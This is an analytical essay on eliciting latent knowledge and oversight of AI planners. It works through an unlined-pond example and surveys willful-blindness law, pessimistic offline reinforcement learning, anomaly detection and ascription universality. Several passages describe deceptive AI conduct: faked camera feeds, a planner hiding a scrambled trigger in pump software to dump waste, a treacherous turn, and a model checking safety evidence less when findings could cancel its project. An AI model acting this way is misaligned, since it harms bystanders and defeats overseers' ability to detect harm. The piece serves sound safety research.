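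Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, applied this reasoning to dangerous products. Consumers benefit when firms must disclose the risks they already know about, but firms learn more when they can withhold bad results. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society. The difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, whether or not it knew of the risk.

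*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) had earlier compared liability rules. Under strict liability, firms pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless, so they have good reason to find out about risks. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless, so its incentive to find out depends on what courts count as careless. Ignorance protects the firm if courts judge it only by what it knew, but not if they also ask whether it should have investigated. In the earlier example, finding out raises the best available result from 4 to 8.8 once harm is counted, so a court could expect a reasonable firm to pay for any test that costs less than 4.8.

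Direct evidence on firms is hard to get, because a test that nobody ran leaves no results. In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed nearly 3,000 chemicals that companies produced or imported in large quantities and found no public results from basic toxicity tests for 43% of them, and a full set for only 7%. A year earlier, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner had argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American injury law encouraged companies not to test their products. Victims had to prove that a product caused their illness, which is difficult when nobody has studied the product.

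The agency's figures are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. Companies may have had results they didn't publish, and a firm might skip a test because it is expensive rather than because it fears the result.

### What the willful-blindness test requires

Courts can close part of the gap by treating some kinds of ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had copied a competitor's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The company could be liable for encouraging others to infringe the competitor's patent only if it knew about the infringement.

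The Court accepted willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge when a defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning it. Knowingly running a substantial risk is not enough, and neither is failing to learn something one should have known. The Court found that the company met both conditions.

This test would not remove the incentive in the numerical example. A 20% chance of harm is hardly a "high probability," so the chooser could still go ahead without finding out and collect 10. At 90%, the test could apply to someone who took steps to avoid the answer. Ignorance is also worth more at that level, because avoiding a 90% chance of giving up 6 is worth 5.4, compared with 1.2 at 20%. The test therefore covers the largest gains from ignorance but leaves many smaller ones. It is also not obvious that simply never ordering a soil test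 counts as a deliberate action.

### Three grades of ignorance

How well the comparison with willful blindness holds depends on whether anyone, or any part of the system, suspects harm. An AI system can end up with an unexamined harmful plan through blind selection, through a learned habit of not inquiring, or by suspecting harm and declining to check.

The factory case was blind selection. The planner dropped the liner because that lowered the forecast cost. Nothing in the system suspected harm or acted to avoid finding it, so neither part of the *Global-Tech* test fits. Punishing avoidance would not change such a search, because the search involves none. Penalizing plans for unexamined harm might change it, since the penalty would alter the scores that the planner compares.

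Even the people who ignored the button through inattention had been told that the recipient's payment was hidden and how to reveal it. The factory's managers had no such prompt to think about the wells. Competition between firms is a closer human parallel. If some manufacturers test their chemicals and others have never thought of doing so, the firms that don't test have lower costs and may drive those that do out of business. Testing could then become rarer without any manager deciding to avoid it.

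Unlike blind selection, a learned habit of not inquiring develops because the model's past rewards depended on whether it asked. A model whose training discouraged questions about delayed harm may no longer suspect anything when it skips such a question. Spiekermann writes that people, too, can avoid burdensome moral demands in an "unconscious, yet systematic way." He describes an experiment by Konow that shows how a self-serving view can persist when there is nothing left to gain.

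In that experiment, pairs of people folded letters and put them in envelopes. Both did the same amount of work, but one was arbitrarily credited with more money per letter. That person then divided the total and kept 59% on average. When these people next divided money between two strangers in the same situation, they still tended to favor the stranger with the higher credit. Other people, who hadn't first divided money for themselves, split it equally between the strangers. The habit affected judgments of fairness, so it is closer to motivated reasoning in language models than to a missing calculation about groundwater. But it suggests that a self-serving pattern can continue after the reward for it is gone.

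Researchers could look for a habit of not inquiring by varying how much there is to lose from a discovery, as tho Pesch and colleagues did with people. If a model asks about harm less often when the answer could lead to its plan being cancelled, that suggests avoidance. Equal rates would suggest general inattention, or a habit so broad that the model no longer responds to the stakes. In Tafveez's tests, o3 inspected safety evidence less often when a problem could lead to the project being cancelled. But that behavior alone can't show whether o3 acted out of habit or weighed the risk of looking.

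The legal idea of willful blindness fits best when an agent suspects harm and declines to check. In that case, the computed-conclusions guarantee can do better than a rule against knowingly causing harm, because the suspicion is something the system has worked out. An honest reporter could give a 20% chance of poisoned wells, even though the system never confirmed it.

Operators would have to ask for a probability. A reporter that can answer only "yes" or "no" might say "no" when asked whether the wells will be poisoned, since that is more likely. If operators ask for a probability instead, they will learn of the 20% chance and can order the soil test themselves. In the case of the unlined pond, there was no such estimate to report.

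## Whether optimization defeats the guarantee

An honest reporter can pass on a possible harm that the predictor has identified, but in the case of the unlined pond the predictor had identified none. Christiano and colleagues hope that questioning the predictor would let people search for plans as hard as before without rewarding plans that fool the sensors. If a harder search also finds more plans like the pond, the guarantee might seem to undermine itself. This objection could mean that the guarantee becomes false, that it stays true but covers a shrinking share of the danger, or that training on it reduces what the model works out. Each of these claims would hold under different conditions.

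### Whether the guarantee can become false

The computed-conclusions guarantee applies to every plan: if the predictor has worked out a harm, the reporter will state it when asked. The guarantee is false only if there is a plan whose harm the predictor has computed and the reporter denies. If none of the factory's 1,000 drafts is such a plan, then none of the 910 that pass the check is either, including the cheapest. If the guarantee holds for every plan, a harder search can't make it false by changing which plan the planner picks.

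A guarantee that the reporter is honest on average would be weaker than one covering every plan. If the reporter were honest about 99.9% of plans but lied about the cheapest ones, a search through 5,000 drafts would find at least one plan it lies about 99% of the time. Christiano and colleagues aim for a guarantee that covers every plan. In their method, a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" invents a case in which it fails. The case must be logically consistent and physically possible, but it doesn't have to be likely. Surviving this game is not a proof, because the breaker may overlook something. But if a search later finds a plan that the reporter lies about, the guarantee was already false before the search began.

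The guarantee may not hold if the system changes. Training might move the predictor's conclusion about a harm to a part of the network that the reporter doesn't read. A plan might also include a software update that replaces the reporter next month. The honest reporter would still answer truthfully about that plan, but people would have to check the next one with a different reporter.

The guarantee is also somewhat vague, because it covers only what the predictor "unambiguously" knows. A search could favor plans where it is unclear whether the predictor's knowledge qualifies, for instance because it has worked out only half of the groundwater calculation. A false answer about such a plan might not violate the guarantee, but it would do little to protect the neighbors.

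### When it covers less of the danger

Once the operators have rejected every plan with a computed harm, the guarantee covers none of the remaining danger, however hard the planner searches. To see whether a harder search reduces the guarantee's coverage, we therefore have to check how coverage changes with score among the drafts before rejection.

Suppose overall coverage is 90%, and plans with computed harms and plans with missed harms both have normally distributed scores with the same spread. If the plans with missed harms score half a standard deviation higher on average, coverage drops to 69% among harmful plans that score 3 standard deviations above the computed-harm average, and to 46% at 5 standard deviations. If the plans with missed harms score half a standard deviation lower instead, coverage at 3 standard deviations rises to 98%.

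The guarantee covers less under a harder search only if the features that make a plan score well also tend to keep the predictor from working out its harm. Leaving out the liner is one such feature, because the saving shows up in this year's costs and the harm doesn't. Running a furnace too hot might also save money, but the predictor will forecast the fire.

Even where coverage falls, the check is only part of the cause. A planner that searched just as hard without a check would rank the same plans near the top, and the check only removes some of the competing plans.

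### When training reduces what the model works out

The Alignment Research Center intends to use ELK in training, so the claim about training is directly relevant to its plans. According to one answer in the forum thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, the center hopes to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If people had all the information the model has, this would just be reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that turns people's ratings into rewards. ELK is meant for cases where the model has information that its human raters lack.

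Under this arrangement, a harmful plan gets a low rating when the reporter discloses the harm, and a higher one when the predictor never computed it. The ratings therefore penalize plans for computed harms, although nobody intended this.

Like a deliberate penalty, selection can reduce what the model works out only if three conditions hold. It must affect the part of the model that predicts harms, the model must work out the harm sometimes but not always, and ignoring the harm must not make the forecasts worse.

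### The defense that an AI can't use what it doesn't know

The best defense of the guarantee is in a comment on Shimi and colleagues' 2022 post about lazy predictors. The commenter granted that an AI system with an honest reporter can give false or useless answers about things it doesn't know. But the commenter argued that the system can't use what it doesn't know, so it can't use it for a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it can successfully turn against people. The commenter asked how the post's examples would lead to disaster.

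A system might plan to disable the vault's cameras on the one night when the guards are away. To pick that night on purpose, it must represent the guards' schedule, which an honest reporter can then disclose. Without representing the schedule, it would pick the right night only by luck.

Shimi replied that ELK treats the planner and the predictor as separate. The planner could prepare the treacherous turn without the predictor working it out, even though the predictor could have done so if needed. Since the reporter reads the predictor, it would have no information about the turn to report.

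Whether this reply succeeds depends on the kind of planner. A brute-force search stores only plans and their scores, so it has no hidden knowledge for the reporter to miss. A trained planner might have some. A commenter compared the situation to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text, because the teacher might have to search a library for a source the student already knows.

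At the factory, a trained planner could write pump software that empties the tank into the river when twelve gauges show a particular pattern, and store that pattern only in scrambled form. If each gauge has ten levels, someone checking the software might have to try a trillion patterns to find the right one, while the planner needs only the one it chose. A predictor that forecasts an ordinary year may never come across that pattern.

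For this reason the commenter thought a separate planner was obviously doomed, at least in a worst-case analysis, and suggested shared computation instead. One large network would do most of the computation and feed its results to three small output modules, called heads, one each for predicting, choosing actions and reporting. The hope is that the shared network would contain nearly everything the planner relies on, so the reporter could read it. Developers could also feed the planner head's activations and weights into the reporter.

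Another commenter pointed out that the predictor works out the consequences of a sequence of actions it has been given, so a planner that read those results would be reading an analysis of a choice it hadn't yet made. The reply was that the planner could build the sequence one action at a time. The network would take in the actions chosen so far, starting with an empty list, and the planner head would add the next one.

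The commenter who proposed this design also guessed at the Alignment Research Center's view, but warned that the guess was probably somewhat wrong. On this guess, the predictor and reporter would in theory need to search an exponentially large space of computations that the planner could have done. In practice, they would get hints from shared weights or from the planner's activations. With the pump software, the right hint would be the pattern itself, which would reduce the number of trials from a trillion to one.

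Shimi agreed that his examples wouldn't apply if the reporter had access to the planner, but pointed out that the ELK report doesn't list this as a requirement. Developers would have to make sure they could always train or observe the planner, and in some projects the safety team may arrive too late for that.

Sharing computation between the planner and the predictor is a good way to keep the planner from using information the predictor lacks. It can't help with harms that no part of the system has computed. It also means that human feedback on the planner can change the layers that predict harms, unless developers prevent this.

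### Whether Goodhart's curse strikes the predictor

A commenter in the same thread asked why anything would push a planner that chooses plans based on the reporter's answers toward plans that are good by the predictor's model but secretly bad. The commenter wondered whether the cause was Goodhart's curse, the tendency of strong selection to favor options whose value is overestimated. Perhaps the curse affects the predictor's understanding of the situation, even if a direct translator protects the reporter.

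The reply didn't settle the matter, because the other commenter had a different use of the reporter in mind. People would consult the reporter about a proposed plan, and their ratings would train the planner, so the planner would never select directly by the reporter's answers.

Splitting unreported harm into two parts suggests that the curse can affect the predictor. Unreported harm is the gap between actual and reported harm. This gap is the sum of two differences: actual harm minus predicted harm, and predicted harm minus reported harm. An honest reporter makes the second difference zero, so the whole gap comes from the predictor, and selection can still widen it.

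Suppose the predictor gives every pond design a 2% chance of leaking, and 2% of all designs do leak. If 20% of the cheapest designs leak, operators who choose one of them will be told the risk is 2% when it is really 20%. The guarantee still holds, because the reporter has passed on the predictor's estimate faithfully.

An ideal predictor would avoid this. Its estimate would take the design's low cost into account, so among the cheapest designs with a 2% estimate, 2% would leak. The Bayes net in the ELK report comes close to this if its links are accurate. A real predictor is most likely to fall short on questions it never had to answer to make its forecasts.

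### Harm that has to be aimed

The defense from the forum works much better for some harms than for others. A harm is aimed at if the plan's score depends on causing or hiding it, and incidental if the plan would score just as well without it. The poisoned wells are incidental because the pond would cost the same if the solvent stayed where it was. A fake camera feed is aimed at because the plan gets its score from the false picture.

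Lasting deception requires a lot of targeted optimization. A fake camera feed has to stay convincing through cleaners' visits, power cuts and changes in daylight. If 200 such events could expose it over a year, and a plan that wasn't built to deceive had a 95% chance of getting past each one, it would last the year about once in 28,500 tries. A long search could still find a feed that works, but it would have to compare forecasts of what the camera shows after each event. To get those forecasts right, the predictor has to work out that the picture is false, so asking it about tampering will expose the plan even if the operators don't understand the trick.

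The pond poisons the wells without anyone having to aim for that result. Once workers have dug it, the solvent moves downhill by itself, and a search through four options is enough to find the plan. The system can't use a fact about the wells that it never worked out, but the harm doesn't depend on anyone using that fact.

Some plans mix deliberate and incidental parts. When a lazy predictor loses track of the diamond, someone has to have designed the false feed, but the theft it hides makes no difference to the score. Asking about tampering is enough in that case, because the theft can go unnoticed only if the feed is false. When the plan builds a smarter successor, the successor designs the deception, using knowledge that the predictor lacks. The commenter who defended the guarantee asked how the successor came about and why nobody had applied safety techniques to it. Those are reasonable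 questions if people know that the plan will build a successor.

Harms that a system aims at are also more dangerous in one respect, because the system can respond when people try to stop it. When the harm is solvent in the ground, the managers can empty the pond without resistance once somebody tests a well, so the damage depends mostly on how soon people notice.

That can still allow a great deal of damage. In the 1930s, manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they were stable, nonflammable and low in toxicity. In 1974, chemists worked out that this stability lets the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine destroys ozone. Nobody had intended to harm the ozone layer, but manufacturers had chosen the gases partly for the stability that let them reach it.

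### Mistakes that any equally capable system would make

A defender of the guarantee could also reply that harms the predictor never worked out are just mistakes. The system predicted as well as it could and reported its predictions honestly, and any equally capable system would have missed the same harms. On this view, the remedy is a better predictor, and the problem has little to do with eliciting knowledge.

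This reply fits underivable harms in general, and it fits the refrigerants fairly well, since chemists in the 1930s lacked much of the atmospheric chemistry they would have needed. It fits the pond badly, because the predictor already had every figure it needed. Suppose a brewery draws its water from the same wells and has a predictor with the same knowledge and computing power. That predictor has to forecast the quality of the water for the next two years, so it would probably have learned to work out where the solvent goes. The two predictors are equally capable, but only the brewery's forecasts require this calculation. Similarly, when Lu and colleagues gave a language model a checklist, it left far fewer hidden hazards in its kitchen plans than the same model did without one.

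Selection weakens the reply further. Suppose two factories use the same predictor, with the same 90% coverage. One adopts the first plan that passes the check, and the other adopts the cheapest of 100 drafts. If cheaper plans are more likely to contain harms the predictor missed, the second factory will do harm more often. The reply can account for the predictor missing the harm in a particular plan, but not for that plan being chosen over the other drafts.

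More capability would help the predictor catch more harms, but a more capable system may also search through more drafts. In the extreme case where harmful plans always score highest, keeping the risk constant requires the share of harms that the predictor misses to fall as fast as the number of drafts grows. If coverage is 90% with 100 drafts, it has to reach 99% with 1,000 drafts and 99.9% with 10,000. Coverage can improve more slowly where harmful plans have only a slight advantage.

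Systematic mistakes are also harder to learn from. Suppose 500 factories each hire their own engineer, and each engineer has a 1% chance of approving a harmful scheme. About five factories will do harm, probably in different ways. If all 500 instead use the same planner and predictor, the planner may rank the unlined pond first at every site. In that case, if a fifth of the sites have sand and wells like those in the example, 100 factories will poison somebody's water. The solvent takes about 25 months to reach a well, so if 20 factories adopt the system each month, all 500 ponds will be in use by the time the first well is contaminated.

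Human organizations also choose cheap plans, and their engineers share blind spots, so it would be fairer to compare the system with engineers who have the same information and consider as many options than with a perfect planner. If the system still does more harm than they do, ordinary fallibility does not fully explain the difference. The reply that the system is only ordinarily fallible is more plausible if both do about the same amount of harm, though that would not make the harm any smaller.

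### Noise or a clever plan

Operators often can't tell which sort of mistake they are dealing with. Christiano and colleagues admit that narrow elicitation can't separate noise from a clever plan that people don't understand. Suppose the planner returns a schedule of 10,000 valve settings that runs the factory at a record low cost, and the engineers can't see why it works. They can use the reporter to confirm that the tanks are full and that the gauges show their real levels, but they can't tell from its answers whether the odd settings produce the saving or are left over from the search.

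The risk depends on whether the odd settings affect the forecast. If 40 on-off settings have no effect on it, about a trillion schedules tie for first place and the search picks one arbitrarily. If one in a thousand of these does some harm outside the forecast, the risk is one in a thousand no matter how long the search runs, and a harmful pick would be an ordinary mistake. But if the odd settings save the money, the search has favored them along with any harm they bring. The missing liner poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because leaving it out is clever over clay but dangerous over sand, and the reporter gives the same answer about both ponds.

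Operators could refuse every plan they can't understand. Christiano and colleagues consider avoiding systems that choose incomprehensible plans, but they worry that such systems may be very effective and that somebody will deploy them anyway. An answer in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* expresses the hope that AI will give people the time and safety to decide what they want and will keep their options open.

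The pond leaves people most of their options. They can test the water, dig up the soil and compensate the neighbors. But getting solvent out of an aquifer can take decades, and if the planner has put ponds like it behind hundreds of factories, much of the damage will be done before anyone can decide about it.

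## Making unexamined consequences count against a plan

The unlined pond passes the harm check because nobody has to find out where the solvent goes. Operators could refuse any plan until the predictor has answered that question, or lower the plan's score while it remains unanswered. They could also flag plans that succeed in an unusual way, or have an overseer who knows more than the planner review them. All of these measures require more than the computed-conclusions guarantee does, and the pond can still pass each of them under some conditions.

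### Questions the predictor must answer first

Under required inquiry, operators write a fixed list of questions about harm, and a plan becomes eligible only after the predictor has answered all of them within a set computing budget. For the factory, one question might be where each stored liquid will be in one, five and thirty years. To answer it, the predictor has to combine the soil, slope and distance figures it already holds. It then computes that the wells will be poisoned, and an honest reporter will state that harm. If the budget runs out before the predictor reaches an answer, the plan has to stay ineligible, because otherwise the rule would favor plans that take a long time to analyze.

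The benefit depends on how strongly the search favors harmful plans. Suppose again that 10% of drafts are harmful and that every harmful plan outscores every safe one. With 90% coverage, the planner has a 50% chance of choosing a harmful plan once it compares about 69 drafts. With 99% coverage, it reaches that chance at about 693 drafts, so cutting missed harms tenfold allows about ten times as much search at the same risk.

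Inquiry helps far more if harmful plans have only a modest advantage. In the earlier example where they scored one standard deviation higher on average, half of the passing plans were harmful when the passing score was so high that only one safe plan in 3.5 million reached it. With 99% coverage, the harmful share doesn't reach half until the passing score is so high that only one safe plan in 7 trillion reaches it.

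A tenfold cut is hard to get, however. Let q be the share of missed harms that some question on the list addresses, and a the share of those that the predictor works out correctly. After inquiry, a fraction 1 − qa of the missed harms is still missed. If the list addresses 70% of them, even perfect answers leave 30% missed, and the even-odds point moves from 69 drafts to 231. For a tenfold cut, both q and a would have to be about 95%.

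In Lu and colleagues' kitchen tests, a checklist of hazard types helped GPT-5.4 much more than a general instruction to track the kitchen's state, but it did little for a weaker model. So the questions probably have to name the type of harm, and the model has to be good enough to answer them.

Operators can save computing by ranking the drafts by score first and questioning the predictor about each in turn until one plan passes. This gives the same winner as questioning it about all 1,000 drafts. Suppose the list has 20 questions and each answer takes as much computing as the original forecast. Checking every draft would multiply the computing by 21. With the ranking, if harm is unrelated to score, operators will examine about 1.1 plans on average. Even if all 100 harmful plans come first in the ranking, they will examine about 64, and the total computing will slightly more than double.

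Required inquiry fails when nobody thought to list the relevant question. A list written in the 1930s would probably have asked whether a refrigerant burns or poisons people, and chlorofluorocarbons would have passed. Required inquiry also fails if the predictor answers a question wrongly, or if the harm cannot be derived, as with the unrecorded drain.

### Charging for open questions

Operators could penalize a plan for leaving a question unanswered, instead of requiring an answer. They would subtract the plan's expected harm from its score, estimating that harm from everything the system has computed, including that the question about the wells is still open and that a search selected the plan.

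Suppose poisoned wells would do $4 million of damage and, as in the earlier example, 2% of all pond designs leak but 20% of the cheapest ones do. A charge based on the average leak rate is $80,000, which is less than the $90,000 saved by leaving out the liner, so the unlined pond still wins. The right charge for a winning design uses the 20% rate and comes to $800,000, so the unlined pond loses. The average rate is too low for a winning design for the same reason that the winner of a search tends to be overrated.

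The charge also makes the question worth answering. A short calculation would show that the clay under the second pond holds the solvent, which would remove the charge and let the operators save the $90,000. For a pond over sand, the same calculation would confirm the harm. As with the people in the earlier example who could avoid finding out, a large enough penalty for not knowing makes it better to find out.

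The rates of missed harms are hard to estimate. Operators could take a random sample of previously selected plans, analyze each one thoroughly and count the harms, but this would not measure harms that even a thorough analysis misses. Giving every plan the same penalty would leave their ranking unchanged, so the penalty has to be higher where a missed harm is more likely.

### Penalties for an uncertain model

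Reinforcement learning researchers already use charges like this in offline training, where a system learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r for taking action a in state s with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is an upper bound on the model's error about what happens next. The weight λ reflects how much such an error could matter later. If rewards never exceed r_max and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, λ can be γr_max / (1 − γ). A policy's total penalized reward in the model is then never higher than the total it would earn in reality, so a planner can't gain by exploiting the model's errors.

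The penalty required by the proof is severe. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error bound of only 0.01 subtracts 0.99, nearly the largest reward possible in one step. The proof also requires u to be a true upper bound on the error. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues instead estimate the error heuristically from the variance that the learned model predicts.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard boundary instead. It calls a state-action pair "known" if the model is guaranteed to be accurate there to within a set tolerance. Any other pair leads to an extra state, HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. In practice, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the method trains several models and treats a pair as unknown when their predictions differ by more than a threshold.

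Kidambi and colleagues also bound what this caution costs. Once there is enough data to make the other errors negligible, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

2R_max / (1 − γ) × E[γ^T],

where R_max is the largest possible reward and T is the step at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, total rewards range from −100 to 100. If the best policy stays on known ground for 500 steps, the loss is at most 1.3. If it leaves after 10 steps, the loss could be as high as 181, so the bound promises almost nothing.

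Later results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the MOPO penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an imagined run as soon as it enters an unknown region, which amounts to MOReL without the large negative reward. But *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often can't match expert performance even when the records include an expert's decisions. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found no HALT state in MOReL's published code, so experiments run with that code don't quite test the algorithm in the proof.

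The penalty has a more basic problem in the pond case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such penalties typically measure a model's uncertainty due to limited data, but the factory's predictor has all the data it needs and just hasn't done the necessary calculation. If the operators trained five predictors on the same records, all five would forecast the same uneventful year for the pond, and the penalty would be close to zero. A harmless new solvent with few records would get a much larger penalty.

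Operators could have the five predictors forecast the water in the wells three years from now, but only if somebody first thought of the wells. Predictors that hadn't done the calculation would probably guess differently from one another, and their disagreement would count against the pond.

### Avoiding what has never happened

Some theoretical work aims to avoid harms that nobody can name. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers many world-models, which are complete hypotheses about how its environment works. It keeps the most likely models given the evidence so far, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, say 95%. It then chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models. The agent lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose instead when the mentor seems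 likely to do much better or when every option looks worthless.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. The proof alters the true world-model so that an event E makes all later rewards zero. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the altered one. If β is high enough, the altered model stays among those the agent considers, and any policy that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another policy or defers to the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β) / w, where w is the altered model's initial probability. If w is one in a million, keeping that risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999.

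This can cover uncomputed harms, because the agent doesn't need to know why E would be bad. For example, E could be digging an unlined pond in sand uphill from drinking wells. Anyone can tell from the survey records whether a plan does this, without working out where the solvent goes. If neither the agent nor the mentor has done it before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do it.

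The protection disappears once there is a precedent. The solvent takes about two years to reach a well, so a mentor could dig several such ponds before anyone noticed a problem, and the theorem would then no longer rule out the agent digging more. The same reasoning makes the agent avoid good things that have never happened. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's performance will at least approach the mentor's, and that it will ask for help less and less often. They give no bound on how long this takes, and their agent is computationally tractable only with very simple sets of models.

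### Upper bounds on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar caution to a check on individual actions. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. The average of the members' forecasts of harm can be too low if the member with the true theory is in the minority. The highest forecast can't be too low, but it may come from a very implausible theory.

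Their compromise keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. The check then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm. A simpler result for independent observations uses only the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted probability of harm. Given enough data, that theory's estimate is also at least as high as the true probability of harm.

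Here is an invented example for the pond:

| Theory of the ground | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Thick clay | 60% | 0.1% |
| Clay with some cracks | 30% | 1% |
| Clay with sandy layers | 9% | 20% |
| Open sand | 1% | 90% |

The average probability of harm is about 3%. With α at 5%, the check keeps the first three theories and reports 20%. If operators want a bound that fails at most 5% of the time, and the true theory started with a probability of 1%, α must be below 0.05%. The check then keeps all four theories and reports 90%.

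Bengio and colleagues tested such checks on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout was too high, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. With α near zero, the check rejected almost every arm, so explosions were rare and winnings were low. With α near 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a check that used the plain average. In this test, the extra pessimism improved safety mainly by preventing the agent from acting.

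The bounds also assume that someone can compute the probability of harm under each theory. They protect against relying on the wrong theory of the ground, but the factory's predictor may have the right theory and still never work out that it implies poisoned wells. Bengio and colleagues list related open problems, including how to correct for errors in a learned estimate and how to stop the agent that proposes actions from finding loopholes in that estimate.

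### Good forecasts for unusual reasons

In mechanistic anomaly detection, developers examine why a model forecasts a good result. They start with many trusted cases in which the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there, and build an explanation of how the model arrives at that forecast. For each new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast. If the forecast depends on something else, such as a false camera feed, they flag the plan, even if they can't tell what has changed.

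This method could flag the unlined pond without anyone mentioning wells. In the trusted designs, the leak detectors produce no alarms because the liner holds the solvent. The unlined pond produces no alarms because it has no detectors, which is a different mechanism. But the method would also flag the harmless pond over clay. And if the trusted cases included sites with no detectors, a lack of alarms at such a site might look normal.

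David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examined the obstacles in a 2025 series of posts that ARC recommends. He doubts that anyone can distinguish harmful anomalies from harmless novelty. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to take the diamond, and the AI system stops them with a swarm of its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason that is absent from the trusted cases. Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could set off a false alarm, while others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger situations.

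One proposed solution relies on the idea that tampering can leave visible inconsistencies when it is only partly carried out. If the AI system does only half the work of guarding the vault, the diamond may disappear, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. But if the system does only half the work of faking the cameras, one may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. A predictor could therefore forecast the results of carrying out different parts of a plan, and people would reject the plan if the camera images in any forecast conflicted with each other.

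Matolcsi sees several problems with this test. A plan has exponentially many possible parts, although a clever search might cope with that. An AI system could hire people to fake all the cameras, and half of the hiring plan might fail instead of producing conflicting readings. An honest system could also be protecting the cameras from a robber who wants to fake them. Half of its plan would protect only half of the cameras, and the conflicting readings would make the honest plan look like tampering. At the factory, the test would find nothing, because every part of the pond plan gives consistent readings.

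He also considers an easier case, in which developers have a slow model they trust and want to detect when a faster one departs from it. Even here, he doesn't see how to match up the two models' reasoning. A strong chess program and an exhaustive search of the game may often choose the same move, but the program's internal activity need not correspond to any part of the search.

Experiments so far have used simpler detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* trained several kinds on language models' internal features, and these separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks but not all.

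In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has yet turned anomaly detection into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. ARC's recent progress has been on a related problem. It has found a way to estimate the average output of a simple type of neural network directly from its weights. Averaged over random choices of weights, this takes less computing than running the network on random inputs. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe without observing one, and then to train the model to lower that estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet.

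If that worked, it could make uncomputed harms count, because the estimate would measure what the model's actions cause rather than what the model has concluded. But the approach requires a mathematical definition of a good outcome. The definition could be far too slow to use on every plan, but it would have to include the wells. According to the same researcher, ARC has recently spent very little time on this part.

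### An overseer who knows what the planner knows

A trained planner may have information that the predictor lacks, such as which pattern of gauge readings makes the pump software empty the tank into the river. Paul Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* defines an overseer that would already have such information, a property he calls ascription universality.

The definition compares the overseer's beliefs with those of another computation, such as the planner. People find out the overseer's beliefs by asking it questions. They ascribe beliefs to the other computation in any reasonable way, for instance by asking which beliefs would make sense of its choices. Christiano has no exact test for "reasonable", but the method of ascribing beliefs mustn't do the difficult reasoning itself.

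Let E¹[X] be the overseer's estimate of some quantity X, let E² stand for the beliefs ascribed to the planner, and let E be our own expectations. The overseer's beliefs dominate the planner's if, for every bounded X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)].

Whatever we learn about the two sets of beliefs, our best guess about X remains what we expect the overseer's best guess to be. An overseer is ascription universal if this holds for every computation, though a more complex one may require a larger overseer. Christiano wants the overseer to need only slightly more computing than the computation it oversees.

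Suppose the overseer says there is a 2% chance that the tank will empty into the river, but the planner's stored pattern implies that it will happen in March. Anyone who knew both the overseer's estimate and the pattern would expect the tank to empty in March, so this overseer isn't universal. A universal overseer would have to know about the pattern.

The overseer faces no such demand in the pond case. It only has to be at least as well informed as the planner, whose choices show only that it has found the pond to be cheapest. The overseer can easily know that too. The planner has no information about the wells, so if the overseer says there is a 2% chance that they will be poisoned, nothing the planner knows would make us prefer a different figure.

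Extending the comparison to the whole process, including the search, doesn't change this, because the factory's entire search contains only plans and costs. Christiano suggests this extension, acknowledging that someone who selects among many computations may find one that tricks the overseer. *Nuances with ascription universality* makes a similar point about training. It describes replacing a deceptive system with a lookup table that gives the same answers. The table has no hidden reasoning, so an overseer could be better informed than the table and still miss the deception that went into making it. In reply, Christiano agrees that the overseer should have to match the training process.

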